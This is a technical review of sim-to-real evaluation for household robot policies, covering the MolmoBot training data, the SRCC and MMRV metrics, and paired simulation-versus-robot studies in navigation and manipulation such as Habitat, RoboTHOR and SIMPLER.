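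*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how scripts produced the training data in MolmoSpaces rooms. Each script has access to the position of everything in the room. It takes a grasp from the MolmoSpaces collection, rejects it if the gripper would hit something or the arm can't reach, and then approaches, grasps, lifts and places the object. If the object slips, the script starts again, and after more than three retries it abandons the episode. Even with this information, the scripts succeeded in only about 80 per cent of picks with the Franka arm, and in about 25 per cent of attempts to open cabinets, drawers and similar objects with the RB-Y1, a two-armed robot on wheels. ALFRED's planner had the same kind of information but never had to handle a missed grasp.

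The scripts produced 1.7 million successful episodes, about 5,700 hours of robot time, in 94,000 simulated environments. They varied the lighting, surfaces, friction, masses and camera positions, and added small errors to the arm's movements. The developers tripled the training weight of moments in which a script was retrying, so that the policies would learn to recover.

They trained three designs on this data:

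- MolmoBot builds on Molmo2-4B, a model that processes images, video and text. From the current camera images and those of half a second earlier, it predicts the next 16 joint positions. The robot carries out eight of them before the policy predicts again.
- MolmoBot-Pi0 has exactly the same architecture as π0, so a comparison of the two shows the effect of the training data.
- MolmoBot-SPOC is a much smaller network, with 108 million trainable parameters, intended for computers with little capacity.

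In the main hardware test, a Franka arm had to put a named object into or onto a named container, such as a mug into a brown bowl. Each policy had 120 trials, 30 in each of four unfamiliar rooms at two institutions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Main source of robot data | Workroom | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulation | 90 | 70 | 87 | 70 | 79.2 |
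| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulation | 60 | 53 | 23 | 50 | 46.7 |
| π0.5 | Real robots | 27 | 63 | 10 | 57 | 39.2 |
| π0 | Real robots | 3 | 20 | 0 | 13 | 9.2 |

MolmoBot-Pi0 succeeded five times as often as π0, which has the same architecture, and this is strong evidence for the simulated data. Part of the advantage comes from camera placement, because the π policies learned mostly from shoulder cameras and only the kitchen had one. In the kitchen, MolmoBot succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 19, although a version of MolmoBot without the earlier image succeeded in 26. MolmoBot failed all six kitchen trials with every object on the table at once, while π0.5 succeeded in four of them.

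A success rate of 79.2 per cent for moving one object is impressive for a policy trained without data from a real robot, but it is low for a chore that involves several objects. If the moves were independent, five in a row would succeed about 31 per cent of the time. The trials lasted up to 900 steps, about a minute, so the rate already includes successes after retries.

There is much less evidence for the wheeled robot. A version of MolmoBot trained only on door opening succeeded 77.7 per cent of the time in simulation. On three real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults occurred in five of the nine, including both successes, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the simulator. The policy grasped the handle in all three trials on one door but in only one of six on the other two, whose handles were on the right, a position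 rare in the training data.

In a further experiment, the developers trained one version of the policy to output target joint positions and another to output changes from the current position. The two did about equally well in simulation, so the simulated scores gave no reason to prefer either, but the version with target positions was clearly better on the real arm. *MolmoB0T* does not explain the difference.

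### What full physics still models poorly

MolmoBot's training covers only rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, because the developers could not simulate soft objects or more intricate contact accurately enough. This excludes towels, sponges and bags of flour, along with the skills they require. Rasouli and colleagues report similar limits in BEHAVIOR, where most objects are rigid, food doesn't deform realistically and liquids are simulated with limited fidelity. About half of the ten commands for making coffee in TEACh involve water or coffee. A MolmoSpaces-Bench test could cover opening the fridge and gripping the mug, but not rinsing the mug or pouring.

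Hinges and slides are within reach of current engines but often have the wrong settings. A simple model of a hinge is

$$I\ddot{\theta} + b\dot{\theta} + k(\theta - \theta_0) + \tau_f\,\mathrm{sgn}(\dot{\theta}) = \tau$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the lid or door and $\tau$ the turning force that the robot applies. The other symbols are constants that somebody has to choose: the inertia $I$, the damping $b$, the stiffness $k$ of any spring with its rest angle $\theta_0$, and the dry friction $\tau_f$. Pham (2026), in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, points out that collections of 3D models typically specify shapes and joints but lack such physical properties.

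Pham had a VLA close the same simulated suitcase with settings from different sources. With values taken directly from an AI model, the lid was so stiff that the robot pushed the whole suitcase along. With settings from another automatic method, the lid fell shut at the start, so a scoring program that checks only the final state would record a success. A version prepared by human experts slid away without closing. The drawers of a simulated cabinet had similar faults. One resisted the push, and others sprang back after the robot closed them.

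Pham's method has an AI model estimate the properties, then runs the object in a simulator and corrects starting positions in which its parts overlap. Of 93 objects, 96 per cent passed the checks for numerical stability, and the suitcase and the drawer closed properly. But stability doesn't guarantee realism, since a stable hinge can still turn far more easily than the one in a real kitchen. A single friction constant also can't represent a worn drawer that sticks halfway along its track or a fridge door that resists only until the seal gives.

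## How prediction is measured, and the first tests in navigation

No simulator matches every friction constant and hinge setting in a real kitchen, so researchers need to find out whether an imperfect one is still useful for testing robots. In a paired test, they run the same policies on matching tasks in simulation and on real robots, then compare the success rates to measure the simulator's predictive validity.

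Several early paired tests of household robots, from around 2020 to 2022, covered only navigation. Navigation is easier to match between simulation and the real world than a task such as grasping a wet mug, because a robot crossing a room should touch nothing on the way. The robots and policies in these tests are now old, but later studies of grasping used the same methods.

### Gap, correlation and rank

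Write $S_i$ for the simulated success rate of policy $i$ and $R_i$ for its real success rate. The simplest measure is the gap between them:

$$G_i = S_i - R_i$$

A positive gap means the simulated task is easier than the real one. Gaps of +20 and −20 points average to zero, so an average over several policies should use absolute or squared gaps. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) propose squaring the gaps in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*.

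A researcher who only wants to know whether better simulated scores go with better real ones can use the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2 \, \sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

Here $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ are the averages over all policies. The value is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) named this measure the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) and used it to judge a simulator. The abbreviation can be confusing because in other fields SRCC stands for Spearman's rank correlation, as in *SpatialQ* (2026), a paper on image quality.

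Suppose four policies score 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent in simulation and 10, 15, 30 and 35 per cent on a robot. The products of the deviations from the averages add up to 900, and the squared deviations to 2,000 and 425, so

$$r = \frac{900}{\sqrt{2000 \times 425}} \approx 0.98$$

The correlation is almost perfect, yet every policy scores at most half as high on the robot as in simulation. The gap grows from 10 points for the weakest policy to 45 for the strongest. Someone who knew these figures could correct for the gap by multiplying each simulated score by 0.45, as the best-fitting line does, but this would work for a fifth policy only if it followed the same pattern.

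Spearman's rank correlation replaces the scores with ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the simulated and the real rank of policy $i$, and no policies tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of policies. A more direct count uses rank reversals, which are pairs of policies that simulation puts in the opposite order from the robot. With $n$ policies there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

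Suppose three policies score 80, 82 and 84 per cent in simulation and 50, 45 and 40 per cent on the robot. The simulation ranks all three pairs in the wrong order, and $r$ and $\rho$ are both −1. But the simulated scores are nearly equal, and a researcher who used them to choose a policy would lose at most 10 percentage points of real success. If the real scores were 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the researcher could lose 80 points, and $r$ and $\rho$ would still be −1.

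Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure that takes the size of the mistake into account. Their paper introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms, and the measure is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\right], \qquad \mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j V_{ij}$$

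The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so $V_{ij}$ is the difference between two policies' real scores if simulation orders them wrongly, and zero otherwise. MMRV averages each policy's worst such mistake. In the example, the worst mistakes are 10, 5 and 10 points, so MMRV is about 8.3 points, or 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. With real scores of 90, 50 and 10, it would be 66.7 points. A tie in simulation also counts as a violation for whichever policy does worse on the robot, so a simulator in which every policy succeeds every time can't get a perfect result.

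The table applies the measures to both examples, and to the three policies of the second example together with a fourth that always fails.

| | Four policies | Three policies | Three policies and one that always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success (%) | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 80, 82, 84 | 0, 80, 82, 84 |
| Real success (%) | 10, 15, 30, 35 | 50, 45, 40 | 0, 50, 45, 40 |
| Average gap (points) | 27.5 | 37.0 | 27.8 |
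| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | −1 | 0.98 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Reversed pairs | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| MMRV (points) | 0 | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Researchers now often report Pearson correlation and MMRV together, as *SimFoundry* (2026) does. Neither measures how far simulated success rates are from real ones. *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds a robot's surroundings in simulation, reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks and an MMRV of zero, although simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all cases but one.

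### Few policies and few trials

The last column of the table shows how much a correlation depends on which policies a study includes. Adding one very bad policy raises $r$ from −1 to 0.98, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the other three. A study that compares good policies with very bad ones will therefore tend to find a high correlation, while a study of similar policies may find a low one just because of noise. This sensitivity to noise was one reason Li and colleagues did not want to rely on Pearson correlation for SIMPLER.

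Combining tasks can have a similar effect. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that learn partly from human demonstrations, has only four methods per task, too few for stable rank statistics, so it computes Pearson and Spearman correlations over all 16 combinations of method and task. But if some tasks are much easier than others, a simulator can get a high correlation just by reproducing which tasks are easy. *H2RBench* also computes MMRV separately for each task, which avoids this problem.

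With very few policies, a close match between simulated and real scores can also be luck. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, simulation would still put three policies in the right order one time in six. The correlation would be at least 0.98 about 6 per cent of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. The *DREAM* results come from three policies, so they are weaker evidence than the same correlations from ten policies would be.

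Every success rate also has a sampling error. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 10 trials, the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval for its true success rate runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. The interval narrows to 27 to 73 per cent for 10 successes in 20 trials, and to 40 to 60 per cent for 50 in 100. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals as error bars for its tests with 20 starting arrangements per task. A researcher needs about 350 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 70 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one. At six minutes a trial, the comparison takes 70 hours.

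Running only a few trials also makes a good simulator look worse than it is. Suppose a simulator predicts the true success rate of every policy exactly, and these rates average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers estimate the real rates from ten trials each, chance typically adds an error of about 15 points to each estimate, and the expected correlation is only about 0.54. With 100 trials it is about 0.90. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as its simulator, found that its correlation with a leaderboard of real robot tests rose with the number of trials, reaching 0.989 across eight policies when all trials were included.

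### Nine navigation policies in a scanned room

Kadian and colleagues asked whether the winner of a competition held in simulation would also win on a robot. They tested the simulator Habitat with the settings of a 2019 navigation challenge, changing only the simulated agent's body, camera and turning angle to match their robot's. In the task, PointGoal navigation, the agent receives the direction and distance to a spot in an unfamiliar place and must reach it without a map. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the spot.

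Kadian and colleagues ran the real-world tests with a LoCoBot, an inexpensive wheeled research robot, in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres. They set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, from easy to hard, and scanned each with a 3D camera in about ten minutes to make a replica in Habitat. A laser scanner on the robot measured its position to within about 7 centimetres, compared with 40 for its wheel and motion sensors, which would have been too inaccurate to judge whether a run had succeeded.

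The researchers trained nine policies entirely in simulation, for 500 million steps each. The policies differed in their input (colour images, depth images, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the rules of the simulator used for training. They ran each policy three times on five routes in each of the three arrangements, for 405 runs on the robot and 405 in the replica. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones less than a minute.

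The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, so their simulated scores did not show which would do well on the robot, where success rates varied widely.

Kadian and colleagues also used success weighted by path length (SPL), which resembles ALFRED's penalty for extra actions but compares distances instead of numbers of actions. The correlation between simulation and reality was higher for SPL, at 0.60, but simulation still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the opposite order from reality.

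### Sliding along walls

Much of the mismatch arose because agents in Habitat slid along a wall when they moved into it at an angle, instead of stopping. Video games often do this to make control smoother. The trained agents exploited this sliding to get around obstacles. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so the recorded path could cut through a wall and be shorter than any path a robot could take. The same policies got stuck on the LoCoBot, whose bump sensors stop it when it touches something.

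Kadian and colleagues list AI2-THOR among the other simulators that allow sliding. In ALFRED and TEACh the problem doesn't arise in this form, because the MoveAhead command fails at a wall.

They then treated the simulator's settings as something to optimise. If $\theta$ stands for the settings, the aim is to find

$$\max_\theta \; r\big(S(\theta), R\big)$$

where $S(\theta)$ are the simulated scores under those settings and $R$ the real scores, which stay the same. The policies stay the same too, so this changes the test and not the training.

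One setting turned sliding on or off, and the other controlled noise in the agent's movements. The developers of PyRobot, the software that drives the LoCoBot, had used motion capture to measure how far the robot's movements deviate from its commands. Habitat drew the actual displacement for each command from a two-dimensional normal distribution based on their data. Kadian and colleagues multiplied this noise by factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and tried each factor with and without sliding.

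The correlation was highest with no sliding and no noise. It rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The table gives each policy's average SPL on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the policy receives | Noise in training | Sliding in training | Robot | Replica, 2019 settings | Replica, no sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
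| Depth | Half | No | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | Full | No | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Half | No | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | Full | No | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | Half | No | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | Full | No | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Depth | None | Yes | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | None | Yes | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | None | Yes | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

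The best policy on the robot was also the best in simulation under both settings, but it led by only 0.01 with the 2019 settings and by 0.06 without sliding. MMRV did not exist in 2020, but computed from the rounded averages in the table, it falls from about 0.11 with the 2019 settings to 0.04 without sliding. The remaining reversals therefore mostly involve policies that are nearly equal on the robot.

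The simulator with perfect movements predicted the real robot's performance best. Kadian and colleagues suspect that this is because the noise model did not match the conditions in their room. The result fits their argument that researchers should judge a simulator by how well it predicts rather than how realistic it looks. They argue that a simulator with a low correlation is of little use for development, even if robots trained in it perform well in reality, because researchers would have to check every change on the robot. Realism still matters where it affects prediction. When they deleted 5 per cent of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces, the correlation fell by 23 per cent.

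The figure of 0.844 is probably too optimistic for other rooms, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room that they used to compute it. Nine policies is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from −0.55 to 0.75 if the measured value is 0.18, and from 0.41 to 0.97 if it is 0.844. The reason for banning sliding doesn't depend on this fit, since a robot that stops on contact can't slide. The ban also lowered the nine policies' average SPL from 0.62 to 0.42 in a set of scanned homes and offices, for which there were no robot tests.

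### Sliding in later benchmarks

Sliding persisted after 2020. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent agents that follow written directions through a building. Each agent ran the same routes twice, and only the rule for contact with obstacles changed.

| Agent | Success with sliding (%) | Success without sliding (%) |
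|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 57.1 | 30.3 |
| JanusVLN | 58.0 | 24.8 |
| DualVLN | 65.3 | 51.5 |

JanusVLN is slightly better than StreamVLN with sliding and clearly worse without it. He and colleagues don't conclude that all the lost successes were fake, because a blocked agent then sees different images, which may also cause it to fail. They recommend that benchmarks include the contact rule in their specification.

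He and colleagues also trained a version of DualVLN to avoid movements that the strict rule would block. On a four-legged robot, the retrained version reached the goal without touching anything in 41 of 60 trials, compared with 33 of 60 for the original. It had also ranked higher in the strict simulation, but a difference of eight trials in 60 could easily be chance.

A strict collision rule can also make simulation too hard. *GASE* (2026), a system that turns scans of real places into simulated ones, reports that a navigation policy succeeded less often in simulation than on the robot, and attributes this to stricter collision rules in simulation.

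### RoboTHOR's paired apartments

For *RoboTHOR*, Deitke, Han and colleagues (2020) built physical copies of 14 apartments simulated in AI2-THOR. The copies shared one space of 8.8 by 3.9 metres, which the team could rearrange in about half an hour using movable wall panels and IKEA furniture. The team kept the cost of materials to about 10,000 dollars so that other laboratories could afford a copy.

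In the test task, a LoCoBot had to find a television, move until the television was in view and close enough, and then declare that it was done. The developers measured the robot's movement errors by hand and added similar errors to the simulation, with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres per step and half a degree per turn. They trained a policy in 50 simulated apartments, with only colour images as input, and tested it in new ones. To separate the effect of a new apartment from the effect of moving from simulation to the real world, they also trained a policy in the simulated version of the test apartment. The table gives success rates by the length of the shortest route.

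| Route | New apartment, simulated (%) | New apartment, real (%) | Memorised apartment, simulated (%) | Memorised apartment, real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55.3 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 28.8 | 16.7 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Hard | 1.5 | 0 | 94.1 | 50.0 |

Success rates were lower on the robot than in simulation in almost every case, and its paths were much less efficient. On easy routes in the apartment the policy had memorised, the robot always found the television, but its SPL was 12 per cent, compared with 82 per cent in simulation.

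The real-world success rates are very uncertain. An episode could take ten minutes, so the developers ran few of them. The rates and average episode lengths are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each type of route. In that case, 33.3 per cent means two successes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 78 per cent. RoboTHOR's first results can't show whether simulation predicts how policies rank in the real world, because the developers tested only one type of policy in both settings.

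These results are more useful as evidence about what causes the sim-to-real gap. Real and simulated images from the same spots looked similar to people, but an image-recognition network represented them as two separate clusters. A policy trained with a 90-degree camera angle mostly turned on the spot when run with the robot's 42.5-degree angle. Deitke and colleagues also tried making real images look simulated before passing them to the RoboTHOR policy. The converted images looked convincing, but the robot never succeeded with them.

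### Three ways to find a couch

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested a robot in six homes that were new to all of their policies. In each episode, the robot had to find an object of a given type, such as a couch or a toilet, and stop within a metre of it. They ran 60 episodes for each of three methods, which took 45 hours in all.

All three methods start from camera images. The classical method builds a top-down map, marks recognised objects on it and keeps driving to the nearest unexplored area until it detects the target. The modular method builds the same map but uses a trained network to choose where to search, for example by looking for a couch in the living room. The end-to-end method uses a single network to turn images directly into movements, without a map.

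In a simulated benchmark, the classical method succeeded in 78 per cent of episodes, the modular one in 81 and the end-to-end one in 77. In the real homes, the rates were 80, 90 and 23 per cent, so the end-to-end method, which had nearly matched the other two in simulation, was more than 50 points behind them. With 60 episodes per method, chance can't explain a gap that large, although it could explain the 10 points between the modular and classical methods.

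The widely quoted drop from 77 to 23 per cent compares two different networks. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions of the end-to-end policy, tested them in one home, and chose one to test in all six. The version that did best in simulation scored 77 per cent there. The chosen version scored 48 per cent in simulation and 23 per cent in the homes, a gap of 25 points.

| Policy | Training | Simulated benchmark (%) | One real home (%) |
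|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end 1 | Benchmark's camera, image recognition trained on simulated images | 77 | 0 |
| End-to-end 2 | Robot's camera, otherwise like 1 | 71 | 0 |
| End-to-end 3 | Like 2, but image recognition trained on real images | 61 | 10 |
| End-to-end 4 | Like 3, but learned only by imitation, without trial and error | 48 | 30 |
| Modular | | 81 | 90 |
| Classical | | 78 | 90 |

Each change that helped in the real home lowered the simulated score. The Pearson correlation is about −0.97 across the four end-to-end versions and 0.41 across all six policies. But the real rates come from ten episodes each, and the difference between no successes and three could be due to chance. The pattern is plausible mainly because Gervet and colleagues identified a cause. An image-recognition network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard measure of accuracy when tested on simulated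 images, but only 0.10 on real ones.

The correlations that Gervet and colleagues themselves report, between 0.20 and 0.70, compare the outcomes of individual episodes for one policy, whereas Kadian and colleagues compared the average scores of several policies. Gervet and colleagues also give correlations of 0.20 and 0.30 for two policies that failed every real episode, although a Pearson correlation is undefined when one set of outcomes never varies. These two numbers equal the share of episodes that had the same outcome in simulation and reality.

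Comparing individual episodes is still useful, because the modular method had similar success rates in simulation and in real homes but failed for different reasons. In simulation, 18.6 per cent of its episodes failed, more than half of them because it did not recognise objects in the imperfect 3D scans. It never failed for this reason in the real homes, where five of its six failures came from depth camera errors. Mirrors and television screens can cause such errors, but the benchmark assumed perfect depth images. A researcher using the simulated failures to choose what to improve would have worked on the wrong problem. Yang, Eppner and colleagues propose comparing the paths of the simulated and real robots as well as their success rates, which could reveal some of these differences.

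Gervet and colleagues concluded that policies should work on abstractions such as maps, which look the same in simulation and reality, instead of on raw images. Later work weakens the case against end-to-end networks. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained a navigation policy in simulation, using image-processing networks already trained on varied images. On a wheeled robot, its success rate was 31 points higher than that of the same policy trained on real data. The tasks differ, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the images were the main obstacle and that better image processing can remove much of it.

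### When less physics transferred better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) asked whether a more realistic simulator is better for training. They trained policies for walking robots to reach a given point using a depth camera, and compared two kinds of simulation. In kinematic simulation, the policy chooses a speed and direction, and the simulator moves the robot to where it would be a second later, unless it would hit something there. In dynamic simulation, the simulator computes the forces in the robot's legs 240 times a second.

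They tested the policies on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in the lobby of an office building. They ran each kind of policy 15 times on the robot, on five routes for each of three training runs. Policies trained in kinematic simulation succeeded every time. Those trained in dynamic simulation succeeded in 40 per cent of runs if trained in Habitat and in about two thirds if trained in the simulator iGibson. The dynamically trained policies moved more slowly and often got stuck near obstacles.

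One reason was speed. In one comparison, the kinematic policies trained for 500 million steps in three days, while the dynamic ones trained for 50 million steps in seven. The other reason was that the dynamic policies overfitted to peculiarities of the simulated physics. Habitat and iGibson use the same physics engine, yet the dynamic policies for one of the smaller robots succeeded in 49.8 per cent of episodes in Habitat, where they had trained, and in 22.3 per cent in iGibson.

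Some realism did help. Truong and colleagues measured how Spot's actual speed differs from the commanded speed and added this noise to the kinematic training. The success rate was already 100 per cent, but the robot took more efficient paths. Noise had made the test less predictive in Kadian and colleagues' study, but that noise came from other researchers' measurements of the robot.

The study is about transfer, and its simulated scores predicted performance on the robot poorly. Among the dynamic policies, those from Habitat had 60 per cent success in simulation and those from iGibson had 20 per cent, but the iGibson policies did better on the robot. The sample is also small. Even if the runs were fully independent, 15 successes in 15 runs would be compatible with a true success rate of 78 per cent.

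Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, moved agents that follow written directions from idealised movement to a simulator that computes how robots walk and fall. The agents' success rate fell by 34 per cent in relative terms. One policy trained with idealised movement succeeded in 21.3 per cent of episodes when tested the same way and in 13.5 per cent when a simulated humanoid robot had to walk the route. The humanoid fell in about a quarter of the walking episodes. Training with the walking robot raised the success rate to 18.8 per cent.

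The two results are compatible, because Spot comes with reliable walking software and the simulated humanoid did not have an equally good controller. Truong and colleagues name this dependence on a good controller as a limitation of their approach. They expect it to work for other tasks made up of high-level commands, including picking up, placing and opening things, but not for dexterous manipulation. AI2-THOR's PickupObject is a command of this kind, so their argument would support training with abstracted grasps if a robot had grasping software as reliable as Spot's walking. MolmoBot, which put a single object into place in 79 per cent of its real trials, is not yet that reliable.

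## Paired tests of manipulation in simulation and on real robots

If a simulated gripper closes on a can a centimetre too far to the left, the can falls over, and from then on the simulated attempt has little in common with the real one. Paired tests of manipulation therefore depend on details that could be ignored in the navigation tests.

Paired tests also became more urgent once general-purpose policies appeared, because one such policy can attempt dozens of tasks and few laboratories have time to run them all on hardware. SIMPLER (2024) was the first large paired study of these policies.

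### SIMPLER

Kadian and colleagues trained navigation policies in simulation and then tested them on a robot. With SIMPLER, Li and colleagues did the reverse, using a simulator to test policies that had learned from recordings of real robots. They wanted to show developers quickly whether a change had improved a policy, so they aimed to rank policies correctly and did not expect to reproduce real success rates. They also did not try to copy the real rooms exactly.

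The study used the Google Robot, which has an arm and a camera on its head, and the WidowX, a small table-top arm watched by a fixed camera. It compared six policies on the Google Robot: three copies of Google's RT-1 saved at different stages of training, the related RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and the open-source Octo-Base. On the WidowX, it compared RT-1-X and two sizes of Octo. The whole study took about 1,500 episodes.

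One obstacle was control. A policy sends commands such as "move the hand 3 centimetres left", which a real arm never carries out perfectly, and a simulated arm deviates in its own way. Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated hand strayed from the recorded path:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert x_i - x_i' \rVert + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \arcsin\left(\frac{\lVert Q_i - Q_i' \rVert_F}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

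Here $x_i$ and $Q_i$ are the position and orientation of the real hand at step $i$, $x_i'$ and $Q_i'$ are those of the simulated hand, and $T$ is the number of steps. Each term in the second sum is half the angle between the two orientations. A search program adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to make $\mathcal{L}$ small. When replaying a successful real grasp, the simulated hand missed the can before this adjustment and picked it up afterwards.

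The other obstacle was the difference in appearance between simulation and reality. Li and colleagues took a photograph of the real scene, erased the robot and the movable objects, and used the result as the background for the simulated robot and objects. They also copied colours from real images onto the 3D models. The Google Robot's arm changes colour as it moves, so they ran every test with four arm colours and averaged the results.

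The table gives the Pearson correlation and the MMRV, the average size of each policy's worst misranking, for each task.

| Task | Robot | Policies | Pearson correlation | MMRV (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | Google Robot | 6 | 0.98 | 3.1 |
| Move one object near another | Google Robot | 6 | 0.86 | 11.1 |
| Open or close a drawer | Google Robot | 6 | 0.92 | 5.5 |
| Open a drawer and put an apple in it | Google Robot | 6 | 0.97 | 0 |
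| Put a spoon on a towel | WidowX | 3 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | WidowX | 3 | 0.58 | 11.1 |
| Stack two blocks | WidowX | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | WidowX | 3 | 0.99 | 0 |

The correlation of 1 for stacking blocks means little. Two of the three policies never succeeded in either setting, and the third succeeded in 12.5 per cent of real trials and 4.2 per cent of simulated ones. With two policies at zero, the correlation would be 1 for any success rates of the third, as long as both were above zero. The results for the Google Robot are more informative, and picking up the can has the most data, with 75 real trials per policy.

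| Policy | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, after 15% of training | 92.0 | 71.0 |
| RT-2-X | 90.7 | 78.7 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| RT-1-X | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| Octo-Base | 29.3 | 17.0 |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3 | 2.7 |

The correlation is 0.98, even though the simulator ranked the three best policies in reverse order. Without the two weakest policies, it falls to 0.62. The simulator clearly separated good policies from bad ones but couldn't show which of the good ones was best. The real trials couldn't either, because chance could explain a seven-point difference between two policies with 75 trials each.

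Even so, SIMPLER was a much better guide to real success than a common method that needs no simulator, which measures the error between a policy's predicted actions and recorded ones. On the Google Robot tasks, that error had an average correlation of 0.31 with real success, compared with 0.92 for SIMPLER.

### Scanned scenes and wrist cameras

SIMPLER's photographic background works only if the camera stays still, so SIMPLER can't test policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist. Many newer policies use one alongside an external camera, and they rely on it heavily. In simulated tests by Kim and colleagues, covering the wrist camera cut π0.5's success rate to 2 per cent, while covering the external camera cut it to 20 per cent.

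*POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system, PolaRiS, that solves this by rebuilding the scene in 3D. A person films the place for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a cloud of small coloured discs that looks right from any angle, plus a solid surface for computing collisions. A generative model makes a 3D model of each object from photographs. Building a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in all.

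Jain and colleagues rebuilt six real scenes in simulation and compared five policies on DROID, a widely used set-up with a Franka arm, a wrist camera and an external camera. Each policy made 20 real attempts in each scene, for a total of 600 across all policies, and 50 simulated attempts. An attempt earned partial credit for reaching, lifting and placing the object. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.83 and was at least 0.81 in every scene.

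With only five policies, a correlation of 0.83 in one scene would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 0.99. Similar values in six scenes are stronger evidence that the simulator ranks these five policies correctly, but they are less informative about how it would rank a sixth, because every scene tested the same five.

The policies also differed slightly between the simulated and real tests. Before the simulated tests, Jain and colleagues briefly trained each policy on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes, mixed with its original data, to get it used to simulated images. The policies run on the real robot did not get this training.

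In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) tested three policies without any such training: π0, π0-FAST (a variant that encodes its actions differently) and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. They adjusted 14 friction and inertia values in the simulated DROID arm until it closely followed three recorded movements. Then they simulated their own laboratory set-up and ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts on seven tasks, under five kinds of disturbance. The simulated and real scores correlated strongly (p < 0.001) and were close to equal.

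This study has the most paired attempts under disturbance of those discussed here, but only seven or eight for each of the 105 combinations of three policies, seven tasks and five disturbances. The small p-value is evidence against a correlation of zero, but it doesn't measure how high the correlation is. Pooling the seven tasks may also raise the correlation, because some tasks are harder than others.

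### Comparing with someone else's robots

Some benchmarks use published scores instead of running their own real trials. These scores usually come from RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test policies on real DROID robots. An evaluator there runs two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, and compares them.

For MolmoSpaces-Bench, Kim and colleagues compared success at picking up objects in simulation with the results of 752 real picks from RoboArena, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. They evaluated three π-family policies and CAP, a set of separate models for picking, opening and closing. For opening and closing, they also used real scores published with CAP, and the correlations were positive but much less certain because there were fewer real episodes.

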